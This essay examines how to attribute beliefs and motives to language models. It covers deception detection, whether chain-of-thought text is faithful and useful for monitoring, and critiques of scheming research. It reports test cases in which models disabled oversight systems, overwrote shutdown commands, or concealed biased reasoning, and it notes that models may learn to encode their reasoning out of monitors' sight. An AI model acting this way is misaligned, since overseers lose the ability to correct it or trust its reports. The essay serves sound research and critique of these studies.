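If we know what an animal wants, we can often work out what it believes from what it does. A dog that wants a bone and digs under a bush probably thinks there is one there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that this is harder with a language model. We can usually assume an animal wants food, safety or a mate, but we are often unsure what a model wants, if it wants anything. We therefore have to guess its beliefs and goals at the same time, and many combinations will fit what it does.

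Language models are harder to interpret in conversation because their only actions there are statements. If a man says a bridge is safe but walks two miles to avoid it, we conclude from the detour that he doesn't believe what he said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two conflicting statements and no other behavior to compare them with. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore suggest that models which act, for example by writing and running software, may be easier to interpret.

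The third difficulty is that a few words can change what a model seems to believe. In one test, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured the President that every document was safe. It also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as a novelist might, so it was probably writing fiction, not trying to fool anyone. When the researchers told it after such scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

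In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence against it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, so that its false answers were honest.

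The comparison is useful, but it doesn't fully separate believing from obeying. A model that simply followed instructions might also treat the two prompts differently, because "pretend" implies a pretence that can be dropped. Testing whether the supposed belief affects other tasks would help. For instance, if Gemini had to choose between instructions for Gemini and instructions for Qwen, a Gemini that believed it was Qwen should choose Qwen's without anyone mentioning its identity.

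Chalmers uses the word "quasi-belief" to discuss such states without first settling whether they are real beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, and that we will eventually have to distinguish quasi-beliefs from beliefs. We can at least distinguish attributions that help us predict a system's behavior from those that don't. ELIZA asked questions but made little use of the answers, so crediting it with curiosity predicts almost nothing beyond what a short list of its rules would. Crediting Gemini with the belief that it is Qwen predicts its answers to many questions that nobody wrote rules for.

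### Thinking

Many recent models write a long passage of intermediate text before they answer. Developers often call this text the model's thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the name gives people false confidence in both the text and the answer.

They have good reason to be suspicious. In a common training method, a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. The program doesn't check whether the earlier steps are valid, so the model can learn to write steps that tend to precede correct answers even if the answer doesn't follow from them. Developers can also deliberately make the text look more like human thought. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and the company gave the released version extra training to reduce this.

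Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the text leads to the answer in a way that a reader could follow logically. They survey work that looked for this logical connection and found it lacking. They don't dispute that the text improves answers, and they suspect that it is a kind of scaffold that helps the model reach them. They set aside whether the model reasons as people do, which they think is hard to pin down.

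R1 sometimes wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, which its developers took as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks a change of mental state, but the model has no such state, and the only difference at its next step is that the text is one word longer.

This argument proves less than Kambhampati and colleagues suggest. Even if the network keeps no private memory from one word to the next, it still has internal activity while it produces each word. If the earlier text exposed a mistake, that activity could represent the mistake and cause the network to write "aha". That word could then make the network more likely to try another method. Experiments on the network are needed to find out whether this happens, and Kambhampati and colleagues say they don't object to research into how the text helps the model.

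Smith and colleagues give a practical reason to keep reading models' written reasoning. In late 2025, they wrote that models were much less capable when they couldn't write out their reasoning, and that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by models depended on doing so. If a model needs to write down a complicated plan to carry it out, an overseer may be able to find the plan. They expected reading the reasoning to become less reliable if later models could do more without writing, or learned to encode what they wrote.

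Both sides can be right, because the text can be useful evidence without being a complete record. In one study, researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the intermediate text mentioned relying on it in only about 20% to 30% of those cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an answer depended on a hint, and that the text mentions this a quarter of the time when it is true and never when it is false. If the text mentions the dependence, we can be certain of it, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 43%. Someone who calls the text "thinking" may expect it to include everything that influenced the answer, and will then be much more reassured than she should be when it doesn't mention a hint.

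### Scheming

Researchers say an AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares early research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Its authors, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, stress that they take the risk of scheming seriously.

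The ape research began with impressive stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". She may have been naming an unfamiliar animal, or signing about the water and then about a bird, and we can't tell which from one story. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". An animal that had learned to keep signing until food arrived would do the same.

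Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including reliance on striking examples and too few comparisons with simpler explanations. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then encountered information that its developers wanted something different, and in some runs it disabled its oversight system. This could be described as scheming or as following a very emphatic instruction. To test which description fits better, researchers could remove the emphasis or add an equally emphatic instruction not to touch the oversight system.

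Those who run such tests can answer that many of them were meant to show what models can do. The abstract that Summerfield and colleagues quote claims that five models have "in-context scheming capabilities". A model can show an ability by doing something under instruction, but it takes a different experiment to show that the model tends to do it unprompted. Readers and headline writers go wrong when they treat evidence of the ability as evidence of the tendency.

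Smith and colleagues also defend the mental terms themselves. They want to detect any system that misleads people because of what it expects them to believe, and we can't describe that danger without attributing beliefs and aims to the system. They share many of Summerfield and colleagues' worries about evidence, and argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. In one of their cases, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities but penalised mentioning them, and the model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsh wording without representing anyone's beliefs.

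The comparison with apes also leaves out researchers' ability to put a model back into exactly the same situation thousands of times with one detail changed. Terrace couldn't do that with Nim. Researchers who study models therefore have less excuse for relying on anecdotes, and a better chance of replacing them with controlled experiments. Summerfield and colleagues assessed evidence from mid-2025 and earlier, and we can't infer from their criticisms of those experiments what later systems do.

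Models' statements about themselves are unreliable for another reason that didn't apply to apes, which is that their training text includes stories about scheming machines. When Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's training as an assistant encouraged that goal, so the model was probably completing a familiar story.

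Motive words are most useful when they make us look for a difference in behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were solving a series of maths problems when they received an instruction to shut themselves down. Some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had told them not to. We might say that such a model wants to keep running, or that it wants to finish the problems. These motives would lead to different actions in other versions of the test:

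| Version of the test | If it wants to keep running | If it wants to finish the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the last problem | Resists | Allows it |
| Another program will finish the problems | Resists | Allows it |
| It can avoid shutdown only by leaving the problems unsolved | Leaves them | Keeps solving them |

"Wants to keep running" is still vague, because we haven't said what would have to keep running. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could try to protect the computers it runs on, the process serving all its users, or just the present conversation. It might accept an interruption if someone saved the conversation and restarted it later. A person's survival usually means the survival of her body, but for a language model we would have to specify what counts as survival before we could predict which shutdowns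 the character would resist.
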